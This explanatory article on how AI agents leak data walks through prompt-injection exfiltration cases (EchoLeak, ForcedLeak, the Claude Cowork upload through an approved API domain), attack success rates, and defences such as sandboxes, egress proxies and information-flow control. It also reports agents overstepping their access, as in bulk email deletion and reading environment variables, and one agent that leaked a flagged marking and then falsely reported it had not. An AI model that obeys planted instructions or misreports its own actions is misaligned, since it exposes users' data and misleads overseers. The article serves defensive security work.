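OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, separates disclosure from destruction less clearly. It publishes one list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models and another for agents. In the 2026 edition of the first list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection comes first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Destruction has no entry of its own, so an agent that wiped a database would probably come under excessive agency, which concerns systems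 with more power to act than they need.

OWASP's list of ten risks for agents, released in December 2025, mostly sorts them by cause (OWASP, 2025). Neither exfiltration nor deletion appears in any of the ten names (Giskard, 2025), but both can come under "Tool Misuse and Exploitation". The software company Auth0 summarises that entry as an agent using a legitimate tool in a way that leads to exfiltration or a hijacked workflow. Fidelis Security gives the example of an agent deleting records it should only have read.

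Sorting risks by cause is useful for prevention, because removing a tool that an agent doesn't need can prevent both destructive changes and leaks. It is less useful for checking whether a safeguard is complete. A team could let an agent delete a table, restore the table, and mark tool misuse as covered without testing whether the agent could send the table to a stranger.

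## How agents leak data, with and without an attacker

An agent may send a customer table to a stranger because an attacker planted instructions in something it read, because somebody deceived its user, or because it made a mistake with no attacker involved. A measure that prevents one of these leaks may do nothing about the others.

### The three conditions for theft

Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a description of theft. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

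- The agent has access to private data.
- It reads untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control.
- It can communicate outward in a way that could carry the data to the attacker.

The theft is possible because a language model receives its owner's request, a web page and a stranger's email as one sequence of text, and can't reliably tell whose instructions to follow. An ordinary email assistant meets all three conditions on its own, since it reads private messages, anyone can write to it, and it can send mail.

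Removing any one of the conditions stops this kind of theft. An agent without access to private data has nothing worth stealing, and an attacker has no way to instruct an agent that reads no untrusted content. An agent that cannot communicate outward may still obey the attacker and collect the data, but it cannot send the data out.

An accidental leak needs only private data and a way out. An agent that misjudges who may see a file can disclose it without ever reading a word from an attacker, so the conditions protect against accidents less evenly:

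| Condition removed | Theft through planted instructions | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Stopped | Stopped |
| Untrusted content | Stopped | Still possible |
| Outward communication | Stopped | Stopped |

An agent that works only with its owner's documents is safe from planted instructions as long as no outsider contributed to them, but it can still leak data by emailing the wrong document to a customer.

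Willison considers outward communication the easiest condition to remove without making an agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available for personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, takes this approach by limiting outgoing network requests. OpenAI says planted instructions can still reach ChatGPT and affect its answers. An agent with write access could still follow an instruction to delete files.

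Outward communication covers much more than sending messages. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which let the agent email its own user without approval. The emails could contain images from outside websites, and opening an email sent those sites a request containing data.

In another case, Ayush Paul found a gap in the rules that Anthropic's Claude chat application used for opening web pages. Claude could not make up an address containing private data, but it could follow links on pages it had already opened. On a test site Paul built, Claude slowly spelled out the user's name, home city and employer through the links it chose to follow. Anthropic closed the gap by no longer letting Claude follow such links.

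The three conditions also don't have to occur in the same session. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that agents increasingly keep memory and files between sessions, so an instruction planted in either is loaded again each time the agent starts. An agent could read a hostile web page on Monday, save a note about it, and open the customer table on Tuesday. An owner who checks each session separately would not see the untrusted content and the private data together.

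### Planted instructions in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, met all three conditions in a widely used product. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's emails and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering an unrelated question, it could follow the instructions and put internal data into the address of an image. The employee's browser would then send the data out by trying to load the image, without the employee clicking anything.

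Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers and reported that it had affected no customers. EchoLeak is therefore evidence of a possible theft rather than an actual one. The same is true of many such reports. In a 2025 article, Willison listed 17 cases in AI products, including Copilot, and wrote that the makers quickly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave.

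ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce reported in September 2025, shows how that route can reopen. Instructions planted through a web form for potential customers made the agent put data about other potential customers in an image address. Salesforce already blocked images from untrusted websites, but its list of trusted sites included a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers at Noma Security bought the domain and received the data there. Salesforce corrected the list and stopped its agent from producing links to untrusted sites.

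### A deceived user at Anthropic

An attacker's instructions can also reach an agent through its own user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee what looked like a normal request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt was routine set-up work, but one step was to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude exfiltrated the credentials in 24 of 25 runs of the prompt.

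If those 25 runs were independent, the true success rate for that prompt was probably between about 80% and 99.9%. The exercise tested only one prompt, which the researcher had written to succeed, so it doesn't measure the success rate of deceptive prompts in general. It does show that a well-disguised prompt may succeed almost every time.

Anthropic explains that its model's defences depend on what the user seems to want. Here the user had typed the instruction, so the defences had nothing unusual to detect. A security team checking for the three conditions would make the same mistake if it trusted everything a user types. It would find private data and a way to send it out, but conclude that there was no untrusted content, even though an attacker had written the prompt.

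According to Anthropic, a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. An experiment that Anthropic reported and Willison describes makes this believable. In it, 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that asked for permission before certain actions. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Claude Code's auto mode, in which software decides which actions to allow, would have blocked 89% of the same commands. However, those commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the step in the pasted prompt looked like part of the job.

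Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment work in this situation. Either blocking the upload or keeping the credentials file out of Claude's reach would have stopped the leak.

After the exercise, staff discussed the successful prompt on Slack, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack and might follow the prompt. The staff added a canary to the discussion, a distinctive piece of text that would alert them if an agent picked it up.

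### An assistant that could not find a file

Agents also leak data when nobody is trying to steal it. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026), a TechRadar article, describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the computer's environment variables instead and exposed live passwords. Environment variables are settings that an operating system passes to programs, and developers often keep passwords in them. According to the article's headlines, the assistant admitted leaking production passwords and human resources tokens after reading whole configuration files in ten sessions.

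A human developer who was missing a setting might well look in the same place. But whatever an agent reads becomes part of its conversation with the model. If the model runs on another company's servers, the passwords go there, and they may also end up in session logs that colleagues can open. The owner would need to replace every exposed password, and could prevent a repeat by starting the agent with only the variables it needs.

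The evidence for this case is weaker than for the others. TechRadar tagged the article with AI Scout, a product of the network security company NordLayer, so the account may come from a company that sells a fix for the problem. An agent's confession isn't strong evidence either, because Replit's agent was just as sure that a rollback wouldn't work, and it was wrong.

Other accidental leaks are easier to confirm because the data is public. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public GitHub repositories. (The Hacker News is a security news outlet, unrelated to the site where people debated Tilde.) The credentials leaked because of how Claude Code saves permissions. When a developer approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves the command,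 often word for word, in a settings file in the project folder. Any password in the command can end up in that file, which the developer may later publish with the rest of the project.

According to InternetUA's *Claude Code допоміг злити на GitHub 31 тисячу паролів і ключів* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same research, Apiiro found more than 104,000 public copies of the settings file, of which 1,122 (about 1%) contained real secrets. The default setting was the same for everyone, so one design choice led to leaks from many unconnected owners. GitGuardian, which counted more broadly, found 31,088 distinct secrets, about 17% of which still worked when it found them. In 263 repositories, the agent or its GitHub automation had itself committed the secrets.

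Anthropic's documentation advises developers to keep the file out of version control. The head of Claude Code's development said the team was considering changes to the permission system and a built-in scan for secrets. Anyone who has already published the file needs to replace the credentials in it, as with any leaked key.

Agents leak images as well as passwords. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026) describes research by Glow, which found the images in public repositories after AI-assisted code reviews. Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, adds that the images included customer records and unreleased features. A scan for passwords in text could easily miss a customer's details in a screenshot.

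### How often planted instructions succeed

Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. When attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt each one to earlier results, they succeeded in about 5 to 6% of cases.

If every attempt had the same chance of success, p, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

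1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.1% and n = 100, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n gives 9.5%, well above the reported 5 to 6%.

Rounding alone could explain the gap. A rate of "about 0.1%" could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, which would give 4.9% to 13.9% after 100 independent attempts. The reported range fits a true rate of 0.05% to 0.06%.

Another possibility is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose the model is immune in 93 of 100 situations, and in each of the other seven an attack works once in 70 tries. The average success rate for a single attempt is then 0.1%. After 100 tries, an attacker has about a 76% chance of success in each of the seven vulnerable situations and none in the rest, so the overall rate is 5.3%. An attacker who learns from failures should do better, which would raise the overall rate.

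We can't distinguish between these explanations using the two published figures, so we can't tell from them whether adapting helped. But the single-attempt rate greatly understates the danger from a persistent attacker, whose chance of success was at least 50 times as high if we take the rounded figures at face value. An attacker can often keep trying, because sending another email takes almost no effort and the theft needs to work only once.

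Newer models have done better. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode, using software versions available in July 2026. None of the 720 attacks succeeded. They covered 72 scenarios that Trajectory Labs had kept from Anthropic.

If all 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about a third of the time. If attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 72 independent trials, and the upper limit rises to about 4%. The true rate may be far below either limit, but only a much larger test could show that.

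Willison would like more independent confirmation, and doubts that auto mode could recognise a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of running a project's tests. Both tests measure whether an attack succeeds, so neither measures how often an agent leaks data when there is no attack.

### How often agents leak without an attacker

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested agents for accidental leaks. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 office tasks in which the information they needed was mixed with information they shouldn't pass on. In one task, the agent had to arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the last meeting. The notes from that meeting mentioned that the agent's company was considering suing the other company.

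Each institute built its own version of the test and ran three models ten times on every task, with a language model playing the user. Another copy of that model then checked what the agent had actually done against a list of specific questions, such as whether an email contained an access key. Some questions measured whether the agent had completed the task correctly and others whether it had handled the data safely. The researchers did not name the models. Combining the two institutes' results gives these shares of runs:

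| Model | Fully correct | Fully safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, closed weights | 55% | 49% | 18% |
| B, closed weights | 58% | 79% | 40% |
| C, open weights | 52% | 45% | 22% |

About half of the runs that completed the task perfectly broke at least one safety rule. A company that judged its agents only by whether they finished the work would count these runs as successes. If an agent never sent the email, the researchers left out the questions about the email's contents, so that the agent would not look safe just because it failed before reaching the risky step.

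The agents usually recognised passwords and access keys as sensitive, but they had more trouble with information they could share with some people and not others. In one task, a pushy customer asked about a late laptop and demanded the supplier's name and prices. In Singapore's version of the task, models A and C met every correctness requirement in all their runs, but none of those runs was fully safe. Model B kept the information confidential every time. A customer who presses for a supplier's prices isn't entirely innocent, but customers do ask such questions, and this one took no technical skill.

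Some agents sent a new employee's welcome email to an address they had guessed. In a real company, such an email could expose any sensitive information in it to a stranger.

These rates come from difficult tasks, not ordinary office work. The researchers chose situations with something to leak and counted a run as unsafe if the agent broke even one rule. On average, the agents met between 80% and 100% of the individual safety requirements in each set of tasks. The results also depended on how the institutes built the test. On the same six tasks, model B was fully correct in 58% of Singapore's runs but 35% of South Korea's.

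Cyberhaven, a company that sells data security, reports a higher rate. According to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026), it tested five models on simulated business tasks, and the agents disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100. The agents had permission to publish outside the company, so both conditions for an accidental leak were in place from the start.

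Agents have no single leak rate, because each test covers different routes. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, lists separate benchmarks for leaks from databases, from an agent's memory, and between agents that work together. AgentDAM, for instance, measures whether a web agent reveals more private data than its task requires. Such tests measure leakage separately from destructive acts, but a low leak rate on one test is little evidence of how much an agent leaks by other routes.

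### Why owners notice leaks late

People usually notice when an agent deletes data. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, was trying out an agent called OpenClaw when it began deleting emails from Yue's inbox in bulk. Yue noticed at once and ran to the computer to stop it (Krebs on Security, 2026). In a business, a missing database table breaks the programs that depend on it, and customers complain even if no alarm goes off.

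A leak doesn't stop anything from working. The same article quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester who had found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages exposed on the internet. O'Reilly said an attacker who got in through one of these pages could take data through the agent's existing connections, and that this would look like normal traffic.

Logs may not help much, because the agent is often allowed to make the request that leaks the data. Anthropic says that after planted instructions have led an agent to send data out, the log shows only "a successful, authorized API call". An upload to a service that the company uses every day doesn't stand out the way one to an unfamiliar address can, as when files left Claude Cowork through an approved domain. To recognise the leak, a reviewer would have to know what data the request contained and who was entitled to receive it.

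For this reason, Anthropic prefers to inspect the results of an agent's tool calls before the model reads them, though it accepts that this slows the agent and won't catch everything. Isolation can also make monitoring harder. Companies found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but says this isn't the same as live monitoring.

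An agent's own report can also mislead its owner. In one run that Baek and colleagues examined, a customer whom the company's records marked as a risk asked for a refund. The agent noted that it mustn't reveal this marking, revealed it anyway, and then reported that it hadn't. Someone who read only the report would have concluded that the agent had followed the policy.

Outsiders often find a leak before the owner does. Apiiro, GitGuardian and Glow all found their cases by searching public repositories, and according to InternetUA, existing scanners had missed 215 of the leaked secrets. Such searches find only public data, so they would miss a customer table that an agent sent to one person.

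### What the counts say about real-world frequency

Public reports contain more deletions than leaks. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, collected 7,246 reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 for the data security company Cyera. They identified 188 cases in which an AI system harmed an organisation without an outside attacker, including 65 cases of deletion and 22 of exposed data or secrets. The category totals add up to more than 188, so some cases probably fall into more than one category.

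Halamish and Tokarev believe that exposures are heavily underreported, because an organisation may not notice a leak or may fix it quietly. The ratio of leaks to deletions depends heavily on how underreported leaks are. If a leak is a third as likely as a deletion to become public, the two are about equally common, and if it is a tenth as likely, leaks are more than three times as common.

The cases also vary in how directly an agent caused them. One exposure involved an AI customer service system at Sears that had its records in a database anyone could reach. The fault seems to lie with whoever configured the database, not with an agent's decision. Accounts of even well-known cases can contain errors. Halamish and Tokarev write that PocketOS permanently lost some data, whereas ITPro reports that Railway recovered it.

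A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, and the company Token Security suggests the opposite. According to the news site Claw Times, 65% of organisations had at least one security incident caused by AI agents in the previous year. Data exposure was the most common consequence, at 61%, ahead of operational disruption at 43%. Organisations may admit in a survey to leaks that they would not announce publicly. But the answers depend on what each respondent counted as an exposure, and "operational disruption" includes much more than deletion.

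Neither source is enough to estimate q, the probability of a leak per run in the earlier calculation of expected loss, because neither includes the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. The 22 public exposures could come from thousands of agent runs or from billions. Designers of laboratory tests count every run, but they choose tasks that are likely to cause a leak. Estimating q would require checking where the data went in a random sample of real runs, including runs that nobody had complained about.

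## What limits on files and network can promise

Nobody yet knows how often agents leak data, but an owner can still limit what an agent reads and where it sends data. These limits work before a leak happens, so they don't depend on anyone noticing one. They can also block an upload whether an attacker planned it or the agent made a mistake.

### Read limits and write limits

A write limit protects files by controlling which ones an agent can change. If an agent can write only to one project folder, a careless clean-up command can't wipe the rest of the disk. Protecting the secrets inside files requires a read limit, which restricts the files the agent can open.

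Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts writing much more than reading. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a user turns it on, shell commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. By default, they can read almost the entire computer, including files that hold credentials. This makes some sense because ordinary programs load libraries and settings from many places and would fail without them. But it leaves the network limit as the sandbox's only protection against a leak of most files that commands can read.

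Users can block particular files or hide their whole home directory except for the folders they are working in. The sandbox has no built-in list of credential files, so it protects only the ones a user or administrator thinks of.

The sandbox also covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude's own tool for reading files follows separate permission rules, so a user who blocks a password file for shell commands must also block it for that tool. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. Depending on the settings, the retry may need approval from the user or a second model, or no approval, though users can switch retries off. For unattended work, Anthropic recommends running the whole program inside a container, a virtual machine or a similar boundary.

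Even with these gaps, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic, because the agent no longer had to ask before most commands. Users had been approving about 93% of the prompts, often with little attention.

### Claude Cowork's virtual machine and its mount modes

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. Many of its users can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic chose a boundary that doesn't depend on their approval. The first version ran on the user's computer inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. The agent could see only two folders on the real disk, one the user had chosen and one with Claude's settings.

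By default, a command in Claude Code's sandbox can read any file that nobody has blocked, whereas Cowork could read only files that somebody had shared. The second default is safer for confidentiality because a password file that everyone has forgotten about stays out of reach.

Within a shared folder, Cowork offers three mount modes, which are settings for what the agent may do with the files:

| Mount mode | Read | Change | Delete |
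|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Yes | No | No |
| Read-write | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read-write-no-delete | Yes | Yes | No |

"Read-write-no-delete" protects availability by keeping the agent from removing files. It protects integrity only weakly, because an agent that can change a file can usually replace its contents with something useless, and the owner then needs an earlier version to recover. None of the three modes protects confidentiality, because they all let the agent read everything in the folder.

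In its documentation for companies that use its desktop application with another model provider, Anthropic says that "Claude can read every listed folder, whatever mode the entry sets." It advises administrators not to list a user's home folder, which holds login keys. To keep a file confidential, the user has to leave it out of the shared folders.

The boundary also has to work as intended. Software that checks whether a file is inside the shared folder must first follow any shortcuts, because a shortcut in the folder could lead the agent to a file elsewhere. In July 2026, researchers showed that the local virtual machine didn't always confine the agent to the shared folder, according to Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine*.

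Cowork sessions now run in the cloud by default. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, each session runs in a temporary sandbox, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. The agent can still open files on the user's computer through the desktop application, but only in folders the user has connected.

### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

If a credential never enters the sandbox, the agent can't send it to anyone, whatever an attacker or a confused user asks for. But the agent still has to log in to services, so a program outside the sandbox has to supply the credential when needed. Claude Code can do this by masking:

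1. The user lists a credential and the hosts that may receive it.
2. When a command in the sandbox looks up the credential, it gets a placeholder that is valid only for that session.
3. The command sends its request, with the placeholder, to a proxy outside the sandbox.
4. If the request is going to one of the listed hosts, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real credential and forwards it.

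If the agent then pastes the placeholder into a public bug report, a stranger learns nothing useful. The real credential also stays out of the session's logs.

If the user doesn't specify any hosts for a credential, the proxy sends the real value to every host on the allowlist. When a file contains other text as well as a secret, the user writes a pattern to identify the secret. If the pattern matches nothing, the default on Linux is to leave the file unmasked, so a mistyped pattern can expose the secret.

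Cloud services can keep credentials even further from the agent. In a cloud session, Cowork's sandbox holds only tokens that expire within hours. Anthropic's servers make the calls to connected services such as email, so the tokens for those services never enter the sandbox.

Keeping a key outside the sandbox protects the key but not the data it opens. An agent with a masked database password can't leak the password, but it can use it to fetch the customer table and then leak the table. Masking still limits the leak to what the agent sends, whereas an outsider with a stolen password could keep fetching data until the owner revoked the password.

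### Masked and synthetic data

An owner can also give the agent data that would do little harm if it leaked. Masked data is real data with the sensitive parts removed or replaced, for example by turning each customer's name into a random code. Synthetic data consists of invented records in the same format. Anthropic recommends trying out unreviewed remote tools on fake data first, because a tool's operator can change how it behaves after a customer has approved it.

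This approach reduces L, the loss from a leak, in the earlier calculation of expected loss, qL. If an agent emails a table of invented customers to a stranger, nobody's privacy suffers, even if nobody notices the leak. No other control is as effective against leaks that leave no trace.

Masking real data is less certain. A table without names may still contain birth dates, postcodes and purchases that together identify a person. Free text, such as a support ticket, is even harder to mask. Synthetic data avoids these problems if its makers don't copy real records into it, but it may lack the unusual values that cause bugs. An agent investigating why one customer's invoice is wrong will probably need to see that invoice.

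### Extra copies for recovery

Undoing an agent's changes requires keeping old data, but data is easier to keep confidential when there is less of it to read. An owner sometimes has to choose between recoverability and confidentiality.

Neon promotes database branches as a way for agents to save their work at each decision point. A branch protects the original database from the agent's writes, but it contains the same private records. Each branch is also another route to those records, with its own address and often its own password, so a team that creates branches for 20 agents has 20 more routes to protect.

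Version history also keeps data that somebody meant to delete. Suppose a company deletes a customer's records on 1 June at the customer's request, but its rollback tool keeps each snapshot for 30 days. Until 1 July, an agent that can open old snapshots could still leak those records. When a developer removes a password from a file in a Git project, the password stays in the project's history, which an agent can usually read along with the current files.

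Keeping snapshots for a year instead of a month would help a company that discovers corrupted data late, but it would also leave deleted records exposed for a year. The company can reduce that exposure by separating the permission to restore a snapshot from the permission to read it. The agent, or the program that supervises it, could then request a rollback without reading old versions. The company could also mask the customer table before creating the agent's branch and keep the unmasked snapshots somewhere the agent can't reach. Masking the table afterwards would leave the real records in the branch's history.

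### Where the agent can send data

The safest starting point for outbound network traffic is to deny everything and then permit only what the agent needs. Claude Code's sandbox works this way. A sandboxed command can't connect to the network directly and has to send its requests through a proxy outside the sandbox. The allowlist starts empty. In an ordinary session, the user decides whether to allow a new host when a command needs one, but an administrator can instead have the proxy refuse every host that isn't on the list.

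An allowlist is only as precise as the proxy's checks. By default, Claude Code's proxy checks the hostname. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy that passes it on unopened can't see which page a program requests or what it sends. To check these, the proxy has to decrypt each request, inspect it and encrypt it again. Tilde's proxy let customers write rules for host, path and method, so it could distinguish between fetching a page and submitting a form on the same site.

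| What the proxy checks | What it can tell apart | What it can't tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Host | A listed site and an unlisted one | Reading from a site and uploading to it |
| Host, path and method | Reading a page and uploading a file | Uploads to the owner's account and to a stranger's |
| All of these and the account | The owner's account and a stranger's | Data that belongs in that account and data that doesn't |

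A destination is the server that data is sent to, and a recipient is any person or organisation that can read it there. A company's own payroll server may have almost no recipients outside the company. But GitHub, an email provider or a cloud storage service has millions of customers at one address, so allowing an agent to reach that address can let it send data to any of them. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can open a path for exfiltration.

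Even the host's name may be unreliable, because the proxy gets it from the program making the request. Anthropic acknowledges that a program in the sandbox might disguise its real destination, and suggests that users who need stronger protection install a proxy that decrypts traffic. Smalley (2026) writes in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that researchers reported a flaw in Vercel Sandbox that could let an agent send data past its allowlist, and that no patch was ready at the time.

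The proxy controls only the traffic that goes through it. In Claude Code, the built-in tool for fetching web pages runs outside the sandbox and follows its own rules. A company that wants one allowlist for all traffic has to put the whole program behind the proxy.

### How files left Claude Cowork through an approved domain

Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview in January 2026, with an allowlist of servers to protect users from exfiltration. Two days later, a security company published a demonstration in which the agent sent private files to a stranger while contacting only servers on the list.

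In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user gives Cowork access to a folder of confidential property documents and uploads a file found online. The file looks like harmless instructions for analysing property data, but it contains hidden text from an attacker and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. When the user asks for an analysis, Cowork follows the hidden text and uploads a loan estimate to that account without ever asking the user for approval. The estimate includes financial figures and partial US Social Security numbers.

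The upload got through because it went to Anthropic. Willison (2026) explains in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that Cowork allowed traffic to only a short list of domains, which had to include Anthropic's API because Cowork can't work without contacting the model. The same API also accepts file uploads from any customer with a valid key, including the attacker.

PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, the smallest of Anthropic's models, for the main demonstration. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, also sent out customer data in a separate test with a malicious integration guide. These were researchers' tests, and none of the reports describes a real victim.

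According to PromptArmor, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the weakness in Claude's chat application before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it. Two days after Willison's post, Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic was updating Cowork's virtual machine.

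Anthropic later wrote of the flaw that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The agent had read only files in the shared folder, and the proxy had let through only traffic to an approved domain. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now says it is better to think of it as a "capability grant". Permitting a domain lets the agent use every function the domain offers. Cowork needed access to Anthropic's interface to contact the model, and that access also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

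To fix this, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts all traffic to Anthropic's interface. Each session has its own token, and the proxy passes on only requests that carry it. A request with an attacker's key now fails, even though it goes to the same domain. The proxy also removes one way for the agent to have Anthropic's servers fetch content from elsewhere.

The check had to be inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell a Cowork upload from any other customer's upload. The attacker's key was genuine, and only the software on the user's side recorded which account the session belonged to. But an agent that took full control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with a proxy inside it.

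The fix restricted who could receive data, where the earlier rule had restricted only where data could be sent, but it covered just one service. If a company also permits a cloud storage provider, an attacker with an account there could try the same attack, and the company would need a similar check for that provider. Anthropic observes that the standard isolation software in its products held up well and that its own custom proxy failed. Other companies that write their own egress rules should probably expect similar mistakes.

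Rolling back the shared folder would not have undone this leak. Anthropic ran the service that received the file, so it could presumably have deleted the copy in the attacker's account, but few data owners control the service their data is leaked to.

### Files that go to the model provider

Most agents routinely send data to at least one outside company, the provider of their language model. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* states that prompts and the files Claude reads go to Anthropic or another chosen provider "with or without a sandbox". An egress rule can't prevent this without cutting the agent off from its model.

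Whether sending a file's contents to the model provider counts as a disclosure depends on whether the provider is entitled to the data. A company that has agreed to the provider's terms may be satisfied with them. Anthropic, for instance, says it doesn't train Claude on conversation data from Team and Enterprise customers. But suppose a law firm has promised a client that no other company will see the client's documents. The firm would break that promise as soon as its agent opened one, even if the agent only wrote a summary for the firm's own lawyers.

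Running the agent on the user's own computer doesn't necessarily keep data from the model provider. In a local Cowork session, the program that manages the agent runs on the user's device, as does the code the agent writes, but the model does not. In a cloud session, Anthropic's servers process any local files that the agent opens. An owner who can't share certain data with a provider has to keep it away from the agent, mask it first, or run an open-weight model on hardware the owner controls.

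### Tracking where data came from and where it may go

A proxy that checks the account can stop an upload to a stranger, but it can't detect whether an email to a familiar supplier contains another supplier's prices. To detect that, a system has to track where the email's contents came from. Information-flow control does this by labeling each piece of data and carrying the label along as the agent works.

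A simple label is the set of people who may read the data. Suppose the sales and support teams may read a customer table, and the sales and legal teams may read a contract. An agent that summarises both has to give the summary a label that satisfies both restrictions:

{sales, support} ∩ {sales, legal} = {sales}.

Before the agent sends anything, the system checks that every recipient is in the label's set. It would let the agent email this summary to the sales team but not to the legal team. The check doesn't depend on the cause of a leak, so it can stop a mistaken email as well as a theft. Systems often add a second label for how much they trust a source, and they trust combined sources only as much as the least trusted one.

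CaMeL, a design from 2025, applies this idea by dividing the work between two language models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes the process:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no untrusted content, and writes a plan as a short program.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs information from an email or web page, a second model, which has no tools, extracts it.
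4. The interpreter stores each value with a record of its sources and permitted readers.
5. Before every tool call, a policy checks those records and allows or denies the call.

A planted instruction can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never receives it. It could still make the second model extract a false value, such as the attacker's email address. The policy can then refuse to send the document, because the record shows that the address came from an untrusted email and that its owner isn't one of the document's permitted readers. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this design with ordinary sandboxing, under which an attacker can get an agent that is allowed to send email to send secrets in a plausible message, and recommends using both.

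FIDES, from researchers at Microsoft, keeps a single planning loop. When a tool returns data that would restrict what the agent can do next, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the contents. If the plan depends on the contents, a separate model without tools can answer a narrow question about them in a fixed format, such as yes or no.

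In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office tasks with planted attacks. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack. When the same policies were enforced on a basic agent, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than that agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1. FIDES did better because it hid data, while the basic agent quickly read something that barred it from acting. With the policies switched off, however, FIDES's added machinery reduced performance. It completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent, and neither was safe from the attacks. Both models are now old, so the figures are a better guide to the trade-off than to how today's agents would perform.

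The main obstacle to wider use is label creep. Once an agent has read something confidential, a cautious system has to treat everything it does afterwards as possibly containing that data. Consider an agent that makes m tool calls in random order, b of which read confidential data. On average, the share of calls that either read the data or come later is

b(m + 1) / (m(b + 1)).

For 20 calls, this is 52.5% if one call reads confidential data and 84% if four do. Blocking outside communication in all of those cases would block many harmless requests.

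Dividing the work among several agents can help, because a label then restricts only the agents that the labeled data reaches. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of tasks and found that labels spread less when there were more agents, when agents could contact each other directly, and when a few agents handled all the confidential tools. With five agents and four confidential calls, sending all messages through a central coordinator raised the share of restricted calls by about five percentage points compared with the best arrangement.

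Direct contact between agents requires monitoring each connection. If every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 connections and 20 agents have 190. The simulation contained no language models, and it counted how many calls carried a restrictive label, not how many tasks would fail. Gregory and colleagues conclude that no arrangement of agents can prevent the loss entirely, and that systems also need safe ways to relax labels.

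Declassification means relaxing a label so restricted data can go to more people, for instance in a published sales total. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes it from endorsement, which lets less trusted data influence a protected decision. Both are exceptions to the rules, so someone has to decide when they are safe.

*APPA* tries to make these exceptions manageable. When it blocks a call, it looks for an approved way to continue, such as removing personal details or asking a person to authorise that exact call and no later ones. The agent can also read a suspicious document in a temporary branch of its conversation. The branch returns an answer in a limited format and leaves the main conversation unrestricted.

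APPA checks each call before it runs, using the label its result would have. One test tool read a confidential ledger and emailed it to an outsider in a single call. A system that checked only what the agent had already read would have allowed the call and detected the problem afterwards.

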